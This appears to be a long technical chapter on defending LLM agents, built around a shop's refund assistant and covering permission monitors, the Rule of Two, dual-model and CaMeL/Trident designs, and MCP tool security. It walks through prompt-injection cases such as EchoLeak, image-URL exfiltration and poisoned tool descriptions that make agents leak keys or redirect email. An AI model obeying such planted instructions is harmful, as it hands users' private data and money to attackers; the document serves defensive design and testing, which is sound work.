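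The service should check each refund and add it to the totals in a single database transaction, before it asks the payment system to pay, so that two simultaneous claims can't both pass. If the payment system doesn't reply, the shop doesn't know whether the money has moved, so the refund should stay in the totals until someone finds out. Millstone and colleagues designed such totals for their proxy but did not evaluate that part of the design.

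### Agenra: permissions that calls use up

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language built around limits of this kind. Each tool declares its effects, such as sending a message to a particular address. Two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application, must both cover every effect, and each permission has a quota. If the user permits two sends and the application permits one, the monitor blocks the second. It deducts from both quotas before the tool runs and does not restore them if the tool fails, because a failed call may still have had an effect.

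A policy can also leave an address blank until a designated lookup supplies it. For example, an application could permit one message to "the address in the customer directory". Text from any other tool can't fill in the blank. If a second lookup returns a different address, the monitor withdraws the permission for the rest of the task.

Quotas make policies easy to break, because broadening one permission can block valid claims as well as allow improper ones. Suppose the shop's policy has a single-use permission to refund a toaster, followed by a single-use permission to refund a kettle, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. A customer can get one refund for each item. If someone broadens the first permission to cover either item, a claim for the kettle uses it up, and a later claim for the toaster fails. The policy also now permits two refunds for the kettle.

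Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the monitor's core in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved, among other things, that the monitor admits a call only if both lists cover all its effects, and that no permission exceeds its quota. The proofs don't extend to the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the core. They also assume that each tool does only what it has declared and that calls run one at a time.

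A second program checks whether a revised policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test it. The checker certified all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending a report from one to two kept every old workflow but also permitted a second send.

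Tests with live agents were less informative. Planted instructions made an unguarded Qwen model send a confidential report in 15 of 20 trials, and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra stopped all of these leaks, but so did a guard the researchers wrote by hand for the same task. The attacks also disrupted the agents' work. With or without a guard, Qwen finished the job in only 5 of 20 trials and Hermes in 10. With Claude models on tasks involving GitHub, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials show no benefit from Agenra. Its main advantage over a hand-written guard is that software can analyse its policy before anyone installs it.

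Agenra's quotas count effects, regardless of their value in euros. The shop could cap the loss at €500 by permitting ten refunds of at most €50 each, but ten refunds of €3 would use up the same quota. Each counter also applies to a single task and has no timed reset, so the refund service would still have to keep a daily total across all tickets.

### Rules that are missing, or out of date

A monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written. In one of the Agenra experiments, a tool that deleted items in batches had declared fewer effects than it performed, and the monitor allowed a deletion that the policy didn't cover. Lee and Lee tested a rule that removed protected fields from a tool's reply before the model received it. The rule kept those fields out in all 105 cases, whereas an instruction in the prompt had kept them out in none. But in all seven cases where a protected value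 appeared outside the named fields, it reached the model. The shop would have this problem if it hid the phone number field but a customer had typed her number into the delivery notes.

A tool call can do harm even when the policy permits it. Across 1,350 trials, Leong's monitor prevented all deletions outside the permitted directory and rejected every forged or altered record. But when a misleading request came from a program with a valid token, files inside the directory were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor allowed these deletions because they were within the token's scope. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the task, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product among several valid choices. Tracking where the data behind a call came from can catch some of these cases.

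Someone also has to keep the rules correct as the product changes. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic alterations to policies to see the effect of mistakes. Twenty-two blocked legitimate work, five permitted something forbidden and two did both. Most of the harmful mistakes therefore blocked a legitimate user, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for listing what is permitted. Nobody would have complained about the five that only permitted too much, so whoever maintains the policy should keep a list of calls the policy must refuse and test them after every change.

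Lee and Lee argue that agents can draft policies but people should approve them, because an agent that could put a policy into force would be setting its own limits. Changes to data labels and tool declarations need the same review as changes to the policy itself. Six of the edits they tested changed only the stated sensitivity of a data field. All six altered who could get the data, but a program that compared the old and new policy texts passed every one. If a programmer at the shop relabels phone numbers from "private" to "general", the assistant may gain access to them even though no rule has changed.

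## Limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether a kettle would suit her. The assistant looks up her past orders, reads the kettle's reviews and writes a reply. She has a right to see her orders, anyone may read the reviews, and the reply goes only to her, so every step passes the permission checks. But one review contains a planted instruction, and the assistant follows it by adding an image to the reply and putting her name and order history in the image's web address. When her browser loads the image, it sends that address to the reviewer's server.

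A check on each call can't catch this unless it takes account of what the agent has already read.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Anyone who can write that content may then be able to extract the data. By mid-2025 he could list more than a dozen products with this problem, including ChatGPT and Slack. The vendors had fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. People who combine tools from different sources themselves have no vendor to make that fix.

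The shop's assistant has all three. It can read orders and addresses; it reads reviews, emails that customers attach, and whatever text the parcel company sends with a delivery status; and it can send email and write replies that a browser displays. The risk of theft arises when one person's text enters the same context as another person's data. A hostile customer's own messages are a smaller worry, because the session limits him to data he already has.

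Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta because it includes actions such as payments and deletions. If the shop closed every outward channel, its assistant would no longer have all three parts of the trifecta, but the refund tool would still put it over Meta's limit.

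The shop can comply in different ways for different jobs. Answering a product question requires reviews but not orders, so the server can do it in a separate session without access to the account. Answering a delivery question requires orders but no free text from strangers, because the server can reduce the parcel company's reply to one of a few fixed codes. Handling a refund claim with an attached email requires all three properties, so either staff approve it or the shop uses one of the stricter designs described below.

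An agent can also change properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first and gains access to internal systems only after software has switched off its outside communication. But Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance if a user approves a warning without reading it.

### EchoLeak

The trifecta was present in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Copilot, which they named EchoLeak, that let an attacker steal data just by sending an employee an email. Without the employee clicking on anything, Copilot could follow instructions in the email, retrieve other data the employee had access to, and put that data into a web request that the attacker could observe.

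Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that the attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its link filter, and its content security policy, which lists the addresses a web page may load content from. The data left through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allowed.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the company finished its patch in May. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the public record classifies the flaw as command injection, although no parameterised query could have prevented it. In *Breaking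 down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the employer's monitoring systems, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

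### Removing tools once untrusted text arrives

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler proposed changing a model's tools according to what has entered its context. He described an assistant that can check the weather, buy products and delete accounts. A user asks about the weather, and the weather service returns a forecast along with an instruction to buy a book a hundred times. Under Brauchler's rule, a model exposed to untrusted data must not be able to read or write sensitive resources, so software would remove the purchase tool before the model read the forecast.

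The shop's server has to label each piece of data with its source and keep two flags for every session. One records whether private data has entered the context, and the other records whether a stranger's text has. If a stranger's review enters the context before any private data, the server removes the order lookup and the refund tool. If the customer's orders are already there, removing the lookup is too late to protect them, so the server must also block every channel that could send data out.

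Both flags must stay set until the server starts a new context, because an attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to wait for a later request that provides the right tools. A customer who asks about reviews and then wants a refund therefore needs a new session for the refund.

#### Measuring the effect with AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that many later papers use to test such designs. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It combines 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker, to make 629 test cases. Each case has an instruction planted in material that the agent has to read. Ordinary code, rather than a model, inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met, because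 a planted instruction might also hijack a model used as the judge. A later version has more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Debenedetti and colleagues tested an idea similar to Brauchler's. After reading only the user's request, the model chooses the tools it needs and loses access to the rest. With GPT-4o, now an old model, attacks succeeded in about 48% of cases without this filter and 7.5% with it. The filter works well because many tasks only involve reading, while the attacks on them need a tool that writes or sends.

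But in 17% of the cases, the tools the user's task required were also enough for the attack. An agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, and removing other tools doesn't stop it from paying the wrong person. The filter also fails if the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something.

### Two models and a set of handles

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed letting the model keep its tools but not read the untrusted text. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. To summarise an email, they would work like this:

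1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

`$VAR1` and `$VAR2` are handles, labels that stand in for data. They let the privileged model direct where the email goes without reading any of it. A planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't act on it.

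Some answers can safely go to the privileged model in readable form. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can verify that its answer is on the list. Brauchler also accepts numbers and other values that aren't free text. In his example, a customer needs a raincoat. One model reads the reviews and returns only a product number, and another, which never receives the reviews, offers to buy that coat after the customer confirms.

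Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated, and a single bug that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. He also warned that the quarantined model could still write text that tricks the user into copying private data to an attacker's website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But a line planted in the notes can make the quarantined model extract the attacker's address instead. The privileged model receives only a handle for the address, so it can't detect the change and sends the document to the attacker.

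### CaMeL

The same researchers designed CaMeL to fix this. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads untrusted data, so text in an email can't add a step to the program. A special interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

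A new value inherits the origins of everything used to produce it. If $O(x)$ is the set of sources behind the value $x$, then

$$O(f(x_1, \ldots, x_n)) = O(x_1) \cup \cdots \cup O(x_n)$$

An address extracted from the meeting notes therefore carries the label "meeting notes", whichever model extracted it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, so the protection doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack. For example, the policy might allow emails only to addresses the user has already marked as trusted, and require the interpreter to ask the user about any other.

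*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks. Later tests by other groups produced much lower figures. *Trident* (2026), which presents a newer design, reports 42.3% with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports between 32% and 52% with five other models. Almost no attacks succeeded in either set of tests, so the disagreement is about how many tasks CaMeL can complete. An operator considering CaMeL should measure task completion with its own model and tasks before relying on the 77% figure.

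CaMeL also needs people to write and maintain its policies. If the policies are too strict, the system repeatedly prompts users for approval, and they may start to approve everything.

### When the text has to decide the plan

A shop employee might ask an agent to do whatever a supplier's email requests. A model can't write the program for that task without knowing what the email says. Zhang and Lu argue that defences which trust only the user's request discard information the agent needs. They tested such defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks in which web pages and emails contain both legitimate and planted instructions. CaMeL completed almost none of the tasks.

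ATrust uses a small, specially trained model to split each tool result into pieces and keep only those relevant to the task so far. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.4%. The agent also completed 61.1% of tasks under attack, up from 55.5%.

ATrust's filter is a model that reads the attacker's text, so it can be fooled. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, an attack aimed at the filter raised attackers' success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%. Relevance is also a poor test of safety for some data. For example, a false bank account number on an invoice is relevant to paying it.

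#### Trident

*Trident*, published in November 2026, lets untrusted text influence the plan but limits the form that influence can take. It divides the work among three models. The planner chooses tool calls without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a data model that has no tools. The policy model writes the rules for the task before any model reads the untrusted text, using only the user's request, the tool descriptions and a root policy from the administrator. A monitor, which is ordinary deterministic software, checks everything the three models output. The design assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy.

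In the paper's main example, an employee asks an agent to process a caterer's email and pay the invoice. The planner receives a handle for the email and uses the data model to check whether the email contains an invoice and which of three approved vendors sent it. The planner may receive these answers because they come from fixed lists. For the invoice amount, it receives only a handle.

The rules already allow one payment of up to $5,000, but only to an account number from the company's own vendor records. If an attacker puts a different account number in the email, the monitor rejects it as a recipient because it is labeled "untrusted". The amount may come from the email because the company has no other record of it, so an attacker could inflate the invoice, but only up to the cap.

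CaMeL's labels are hard to apply to a planner that keeps changing its plan. If each decision inherited the labels of everything the planner had learned, nearly every action would soon count as untrusted and the task would stall. Trident instead measures how much the planner has learned. A choice among $k$ answers carries $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among three vendors about 1.58. The monitor deducts these from an influence budget $\beta$. Failures and refusals can also reveal something, so it deducts them from a feedback budget $\sigma$. If everything else stays the same, including the models' random choices and the user's decisions, an attacker's text can lead to at most

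$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different sequences of visible actions and replies. The researchers checked the proof in Lean.

This limit is very loose in practice. On the paper's benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total allow almost 17 million sequences. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, and the paper attributes the results to the handles, the policies and the user's review.

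That benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on the untrusted text. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 when the test software granted every approval request. The table includes Progent, the design by Shi and colleagues in which a model drafts the policy.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
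|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Progent | 64.0% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 33.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

Progent does much worse on ReplanInject because planted text can influence its policy updates. Attacks tuned against Trident raised its worst figure on ReplanInject to 10.0%. None of the attacks on Trident in this benchmark would have succeeded if the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. A careless user gets less protection. Trident asks for approval about once per attacked run and costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most about $0.05 for an agent with no defence.

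The researchers avoided the newest models because those resist the attacks in these benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence. The results therefore help estimate how much protection a design adds when an attack fools the model, but not how often attacks fool current models.

They also bear on Zhang and Lu's objection. *Trident* examined 48 of its failed runs and found that only one failed because the planner needed text that was hidden from it. In 27, the planner picked the wrong record, value or tool, which a better model might avoid. So hiding text from the planner doesn't seem to block much useful work, whereas fixing the whole plan in advance does. Trident still completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs on the 18 tasks where the right actions depend on the text.

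### One refund email, with a label on every value

The shop's refunds follow nearly the same steps every time, so it can set most of the plan in advance. Suppose a logged-in customer writes that her €38 kettle is broken, asks for a refund and attaches an email from a repairer. The email contains planted instructions to send €380 to a bank account and her order history to an outside address.

1. The server stores the email under a handle and labels it "outsider". The planner receives the customer's message and the handle.
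2. The planner asks the data model whether the email confirms a fault, and which of the customer's four recent orders it concerns, if any.
3. The data model answers "yes" and picks the kettle. The server checks that both answers are on the permitted lists and passes them to the planner.
4. The planner proposes a refund for that order. The refund service takes the price from the order database, makes its usual checks and pays.
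5. The data model drafts a reply, which the server stores under another handle. The email service sends it to the address on the account.

| Value | Origin label | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Login session | Order lookup, refund service, email service |
| Typed request | Customer | Planner |
| Text of the repairer's email | Outsider | Data model |
| "Fault confirmed: yes" | Outsider, limited to two answers | Planner |
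| Order number | Order database, selected by outsider's text | Planner, refund service |
| Price of €38 | Order database, through the same selection | Refund amount |
| €380 and the bank account number | Outsider | Nowhere outside the data model |
| Customer's email address | Account record | Recipient of the reply |
| Drafted reply | Outsider and order database | Body of the reply, as plain text |

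Even if the planted lines completely control the data model, it can return only ten combinations of answers (about 3.3 bits), because it answers yes or no and picks one of the four orders or none. The worst result is a refund on another of her orders, perhaps a working toaster, within the usual limits. The bank account number can't be passed to the refund tool, which has no field for it, and the reply can't be sent to the outside address.

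The reply is still a risk, since the planted lines could cause it to include a fraudulent phone number for the customer to call. For a routine confirmation, the shop can avoid this by using a standard text and filling in the order and the amount.

The labels also work only if the customer attaches the email. If she pastes it into the chat, the server can't separate her words from the email's, and the planner treats the planted lines as part of her request. Willison identified this weakness in his two-model design. The refund service's own checks therefore still have to work even when the planner follows the planted instructions.

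### Closing the ways out

A link can also carry data in its address, but unlike an image, it sends the data only when the user clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to Microsoft in February 2024, more than a year before EchoLeak became public. A phishing email could make Copilot find sensitive information in the user's inbox and hide it in a link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon stopped displaying links in its Q for Business assistant to address a similar problem.

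An agent that can only read web pages can still leak data, because the address it requests can contain the data. Meta suggests letting an agent open only addresses that a trusted source returned. The agent then can't add anything to the address, but its choice of address can still reveal something. If it can choose among 1,024 addresses, each request reveals up to ten bits to anyone who can see which one it opened, so two requests would be enough to leak a four-digit code.

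An approved list of destinations helps, but data can get out through an approved destination in several ways:

- **The destination passes requests on.** EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service in this way.
- **Anyone can have an account there.** If an agent may write to a code-hosting site, it may be able to write to an attacker's project on that site.
- **The attacker can read the place where the agent writes.** In the Supabase attack, this was the attacker's own support ticket.
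- **The action itself reveals something.** *Trident* gives the example of a meeting invitation: accepting it tells the sender when the user has nothing else on.

Sometimes the attacker only needs the agent to contact a site. With one of its models, *Trident* recorded a single AgentDojo attack that succeeded without any request for approval. The planted instruction was to visit a web page, which the root policy allowed for every task.

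The operator should therefore check who can read what arrives at each destination, as well as who owns the destination. The shop can show replies as plain text, restrict where email goes, and have the model recommend products by number while the server adds the links. The support assistant doesn't need general web access.

### False facts and open-ended requests

None of these designs can verify that a document is true. A forged repair report would get the correct label, "outsider", and the data model would correctly output that the report confirms a fault. The shop can't simply ignore a report it asked for. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with planted text that makes a model recommend that hotel. The agent makes no unusual tool call, because the attacker wanted only the recommendation.

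Arunkumar and colleagues describe the same problem in factory maintenance. An agent may receive a false estimate that a healthy machine has only three operating cycles left, and the estimate can pass every check on permissions and origins. They compare each estimate with the machine's own history, since its remaining life can't go up and can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The shop could similarly compare a repair report with the parcel company's damage records or ask for a photo. The running totals in the refund service limit the loss from any false reports that these checks miss.

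A false answer can also choose between two permitted actions. One wrong "yes" is enough to trigger a refund, however small the influence budget.

Requests that let the text decide what the agent does, such as "do what this email says", are the hardest to defend, because a planted instruction looks just like the ones the user wants followed. On the three tasks of this kind in ReplanInject, 14% to 28% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the test software granted every approval. Shop staff who use an agent for suppliers' emails should name the actions they want, such as updating a delivery date, so that the monitor can compare each proposed call with those actions.

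## Connecting tools that someone else runs

The shop wrote its own refund service and can read the code. Another company runs parcel tracking, which the shop reaches through a tool server, a program that offers tools over MCP. Connecting to such a server creates up to four security risks. The server's description of its tool and the tool's results both enter the model's context. The server also receives whatever arguments the agent sends. If the tool is installed as a package, the other company's code runs on the operator's machine or a user's.

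### Instructions hidden in a description

A model uses a tool's description to determine what the tool does and when to use it. In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* showed that the description can also contain unrelated instructions. The security company built a tool that appeared to add two numbers, then connected it to the Cursor code editor. Hidden text in the description made Cursor's agent read the user's private login keys and pass them to the tool as an argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full arguments.

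In a second experiment, the agent also had an email tool from a trustworthy server. The adding tool's description made the agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. An attacker therefore doesn't need the agent to call the malicious tool. Invariant Labs also warned of "rug pulls", in which a server's operator changes a tool's description after the user has approved it.

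The model is supposed to follow tool descriptions, which often sit beside the operator's own instructions, whereas a planted product review at least arrives as data.

### How well poisoned tools work now

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's plain interface (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict, but the rate depended heavily on the model: 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

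The 2,113 attacks counted as successful had a range of outcomes. In 255 of them, the researchers' test server received the planted secret. In 1,067 others, the agent called one of the attacker's tools, which in this experiment only logged the call. Every model faced the same scenarios, which drew on published techniques, so the best models may have been trained on similar attacks.

The frameworks added almost no protection, and none inspected the descriptions. In nine of the 12 set-ups, between 23% and 26% of attacks succeeded. Pydantic AI did better (16.6%) because it refuses two tools with the same name, which happened to block the attacks that reused a trusted tool's name. Finished products differ more. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven MCP clients with four kinds of attack and found attack success rates from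 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. This position is defensible for a library whose users choose their own servers, but it leaves the checking to the operator.

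### Reviewing a tool, then watching for changes

The official MCP registry held 49,562 records on 24 October 2026, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), but it's a poor basis for reviewing a server. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected 72,606 version records from the registry in August, and none contained tool definitions because the format has no place for them. A reviewer has to connect to the live server and request its list of tools, preferably with the permissions the product will have, since a server may offer different tools to different callers.

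In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the servers tested, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a common standard for issuing and checking access tokens. Some of those may use another form of authentication, but Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which 40.55% had none at all. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later. Many were perhaps demonstrations that no business relied on, but a reviewer should still ask who runs a server and whether they will keep it running.

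Before admitting a tool, someone should read its full definition, including its parameter descriptions, as if it were being added to the system prompt. A scanner can help with the first pass, though Shaikh and Montaruli's caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Labels such as "read-only" don't prove how a tool behaves, because whoever runs the server writes them. Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) call these labels hints and advise using network controls or sandboxing where an operator needs a guarantee.

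The operator then saves the approved definition $d_0$ and its hash $H(d_0)$, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each time the software loads the tool, it compares the hash of the current definition $d_t$ and accepts the tool only if

$$H(d_t) = H(d_0)$$

If the hashes differ, the software disables the tool and alerts someone, showing the old and new text side by side. The hashed definition should include the description, the parameters and the output format. MCP lets servers announce changes to their tool lists, but an attacker who controls the server can choose not to send the announcement. Operators also can't assume their software already makes this comparison. *MCP-38* (2026) reported in March that clients didn't alert users to changed definitions, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compared them.

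For a tool that runs locally, the operator can also pin the package version, so that new code arrives only when someone installs it. *Why MCP security is different* points out that each installation is a chance to re-check the package, though few people do. A remote server offers no such chance, and its code can change while its description stays the same.

*ProbeID* (2026) looks for that kind of change by repeating saved calls and comparing the results. After 77 days it counted seven tools that had drifted, and its acceptance rule rejected three of them. Results can also change for harmless reasons. A weather forecast is different every day, and one apparent change came from a renamed path on the researchers' machine. Repeated calls are therefore more useful for flagging tools to review than for proving a server safe.

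### Results, errors and arguments

A product should treat a tool's result as untrusted input. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool declare an output format, and the protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients check results against it. But the company that runs the tool also writes the format, and may include a free-text field. The operator therefore needs to check results against its own format, which should contain only the fields the product uses.

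A tool's error messages need the same care because they are also text from the other company, and the specification recommends passing them to the model so that it can correct its call. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more information, such as a user name. The client should decline unless the operator has approved that request in advance.

The company that runs a tool receives everything the agent puts in the tool's arguments, and the operator can't take it back. A manipulated model could use a free-text parameter such as "notes" to send that company private data. The operator can remove such parameters and, where possible, fill in the rest from its own records.

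### Code that runs on your own machine

Without a sandbox, a malicious local server runs with the same privileges as the program that started it, so it can read the user's files without having to fool the model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. Few users could tell whether such a command is safe, so the document's advice to run the server in a sandbox matters more.

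A sandbox is an isolated environment that gives a program access only to listed resources. A tool that checks code style might get read access to one project folder and no network access. If a tool needs both files and a network connection, the sandbox can restrict the connection to one address, but the tool can still send the files it reads to that address.

Local servers normally take their credentials from environment variables. If the client starts each server with a copy of its entire environment, every server gets every other server's credentials. The client should pass each server only that server's credentials.

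### MCP's authorisation rules

The latest revision of MCP is dated 28 July 2026, and the roadmap of the Model Context Protocol sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. For remote servers that use it, the rules follow OAuth. If the parcel company's server did so, the shop would connect like this:

1. The shop's client sends a request without a token. The parcel server refuses it and says where to find a document naming its authorisation server, the service that issues its tokens.
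2. The client fetches the document, finds the authorisation server and records its identity.
3. The client requests a token. It must name the parcel server by its canonical URI, in effect its full web address, and should ask only for the permissions it needs.
4. The authorisation server issues a token for that address.
5. The client sends the token with every request. The parcel server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it.

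The address identifies the server because display names needn't be unique. At step 2 the client fetches addresses that another company supplied, so it should refuse any that point into the shop's internal network.

If the shop used one token for both parcel tracking and its email service, anyone who broke into the parcel company could copy the token and send email as the shop. With a separate token for each server, the email service would refuse the copy. This works only if the email service checks which server the token was issued for and the authorisation server can tie tokens to an address. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that some authorisation servers may not support this.

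The parcel company might look up foreign parcels through another carrier. MCP forbids it to pass on the shop's token, so it has to get its own from the carrier's authorisation server. If it forwarded the shop's token, the carrier's logs could show the request as coming from the wrong party. The carrier might also assume that the parcel company had validated the token, and so become a confused deputy.

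#### What changed in 2026

The July revision addressed an attack on clients that use several authorisation servers, in which a malicious server tricks a client into sending it a login code issued by an honest server. Before using a code, clients must now compare the issuer named in the response with the one they recorded. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), authorisation servers should include the issuer in the response but don't yet have to. Clients also must not reuse their own credentials with a different authorisation server.

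The revision removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is now independent of earlier ones. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the client a handle to send back with later calls. The server must check that the handle belongs to the caller, because otherwise anyone who obtained it could use the basket.

Requests to remote servers must also name the tool in an HTTP header. According to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026), gateways can use this header to authorise calls without reading the message body. This check is reliable only if the header and body are guaranteed to name the same tool.

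These rules establish who is calling a server and limit where a stolen token works, but a malicious server can follow all of them and still put instructions in its tool descriptions.

### The parcel-tracking tool, field by field

The shop needs one tool from the parcel company and writes its own description of that tool for the model, so none of the company's wording enters the context. The shop's server then applies a rule to everything that crosses the boundary.

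| What crosses | Direction | The shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking number | Out | Must match an order on the logged-in account |
| Access token | Out | Works only at the parcel server, and only for reading a status |
| Status | In | One of six codes: label printed, in transit, out for delivery, delivered, returned, lost |
| Date | In | One of the 60 days starting with dispatch |
| Other text, errors, requests for information | In | Discarded |

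If the status or the date breaks its rule, the model receives "status unavailable". Otherwise the server writes a sentence from the two values, such as "The parcel was delivered on 3 March." The company therefore cannot send the model a sentence of its own. It can only choose among $6 \times 60 + 1 = 361$ results, including "status unavailable", which is about 8.5 bits per lookup.

If attackers took over the parcel company, they could still report false information. They could mark lost parcels as delivered, making it harder for honest customers to get their money back, or mark delivered parcels as lost. If the shop refunds lost parcels automatically, the running totals in the refund service would cap the loss at €50 per order and €1,000 a day. The shop could also pause automatic refunds when the share of parcels reported lost jumps, say from one in 200 to one in ten.

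The attackers would also have the customers' names and addresses, which the company needs for deliveries, and could see from the lookups which parcels customers were asking about. They could send those customers convincing messages about real parcels, with a link to a fraudulent payment page. Those messages would not pass through the shop's systems, so the shop could only warn its customers.

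## Choosing and limiting gateways and routers

The shop sends the parcel company little more than a tracking number. It has to share more with the router, because the model needs the ticket to answer it, and everything sent to the model passes through the router. The shop therefore has to decide whether it needs a router at all, which one to use, and how much damage a bad one could do.

### What happens inside a router

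A gateway, like a router, decrypts the traffic it forwards. In one round of the kettle ticket, the router does the following:

1. It accepts a TLS connection from the shop's gateway and decrypts the request, which contains the whole context and the key that the router's company issued to the shop.
2. It checks the key and looks for a provider account that can serve the model the shop asked for.
3. It swaps the shop's key for the provider's key, opens a new TLS connection and sends the request on.
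4. It decrypts the provider's reply, counts the tokens for the bill and encrypts the reply again for the shop.

Besides the ticket and the reply, the router therefore holds both keys unencrypted. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* writes the reply that finally arrives as

$$\tilde r = \rho(q, h, r)$$

where $q$ is the request, $h$ the conversation so far, $r$ the provider's reply and $\rho$ whatever the router does to it. An honest router returns $r$ unchanged, but the shop receives only $\tilde r$.

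### Forwarding a request or choosing the model

The word "router" also covers software that chooses which model answers, for example by sending easy questions to a cheap model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* distinguishes this from forwarding, where the customer names the model and the router only finds an account that can run it.

Software that only forwards requests needs the model's name and could in principle work without reading the ticket, but software that judges how hard a question is has to read the question.

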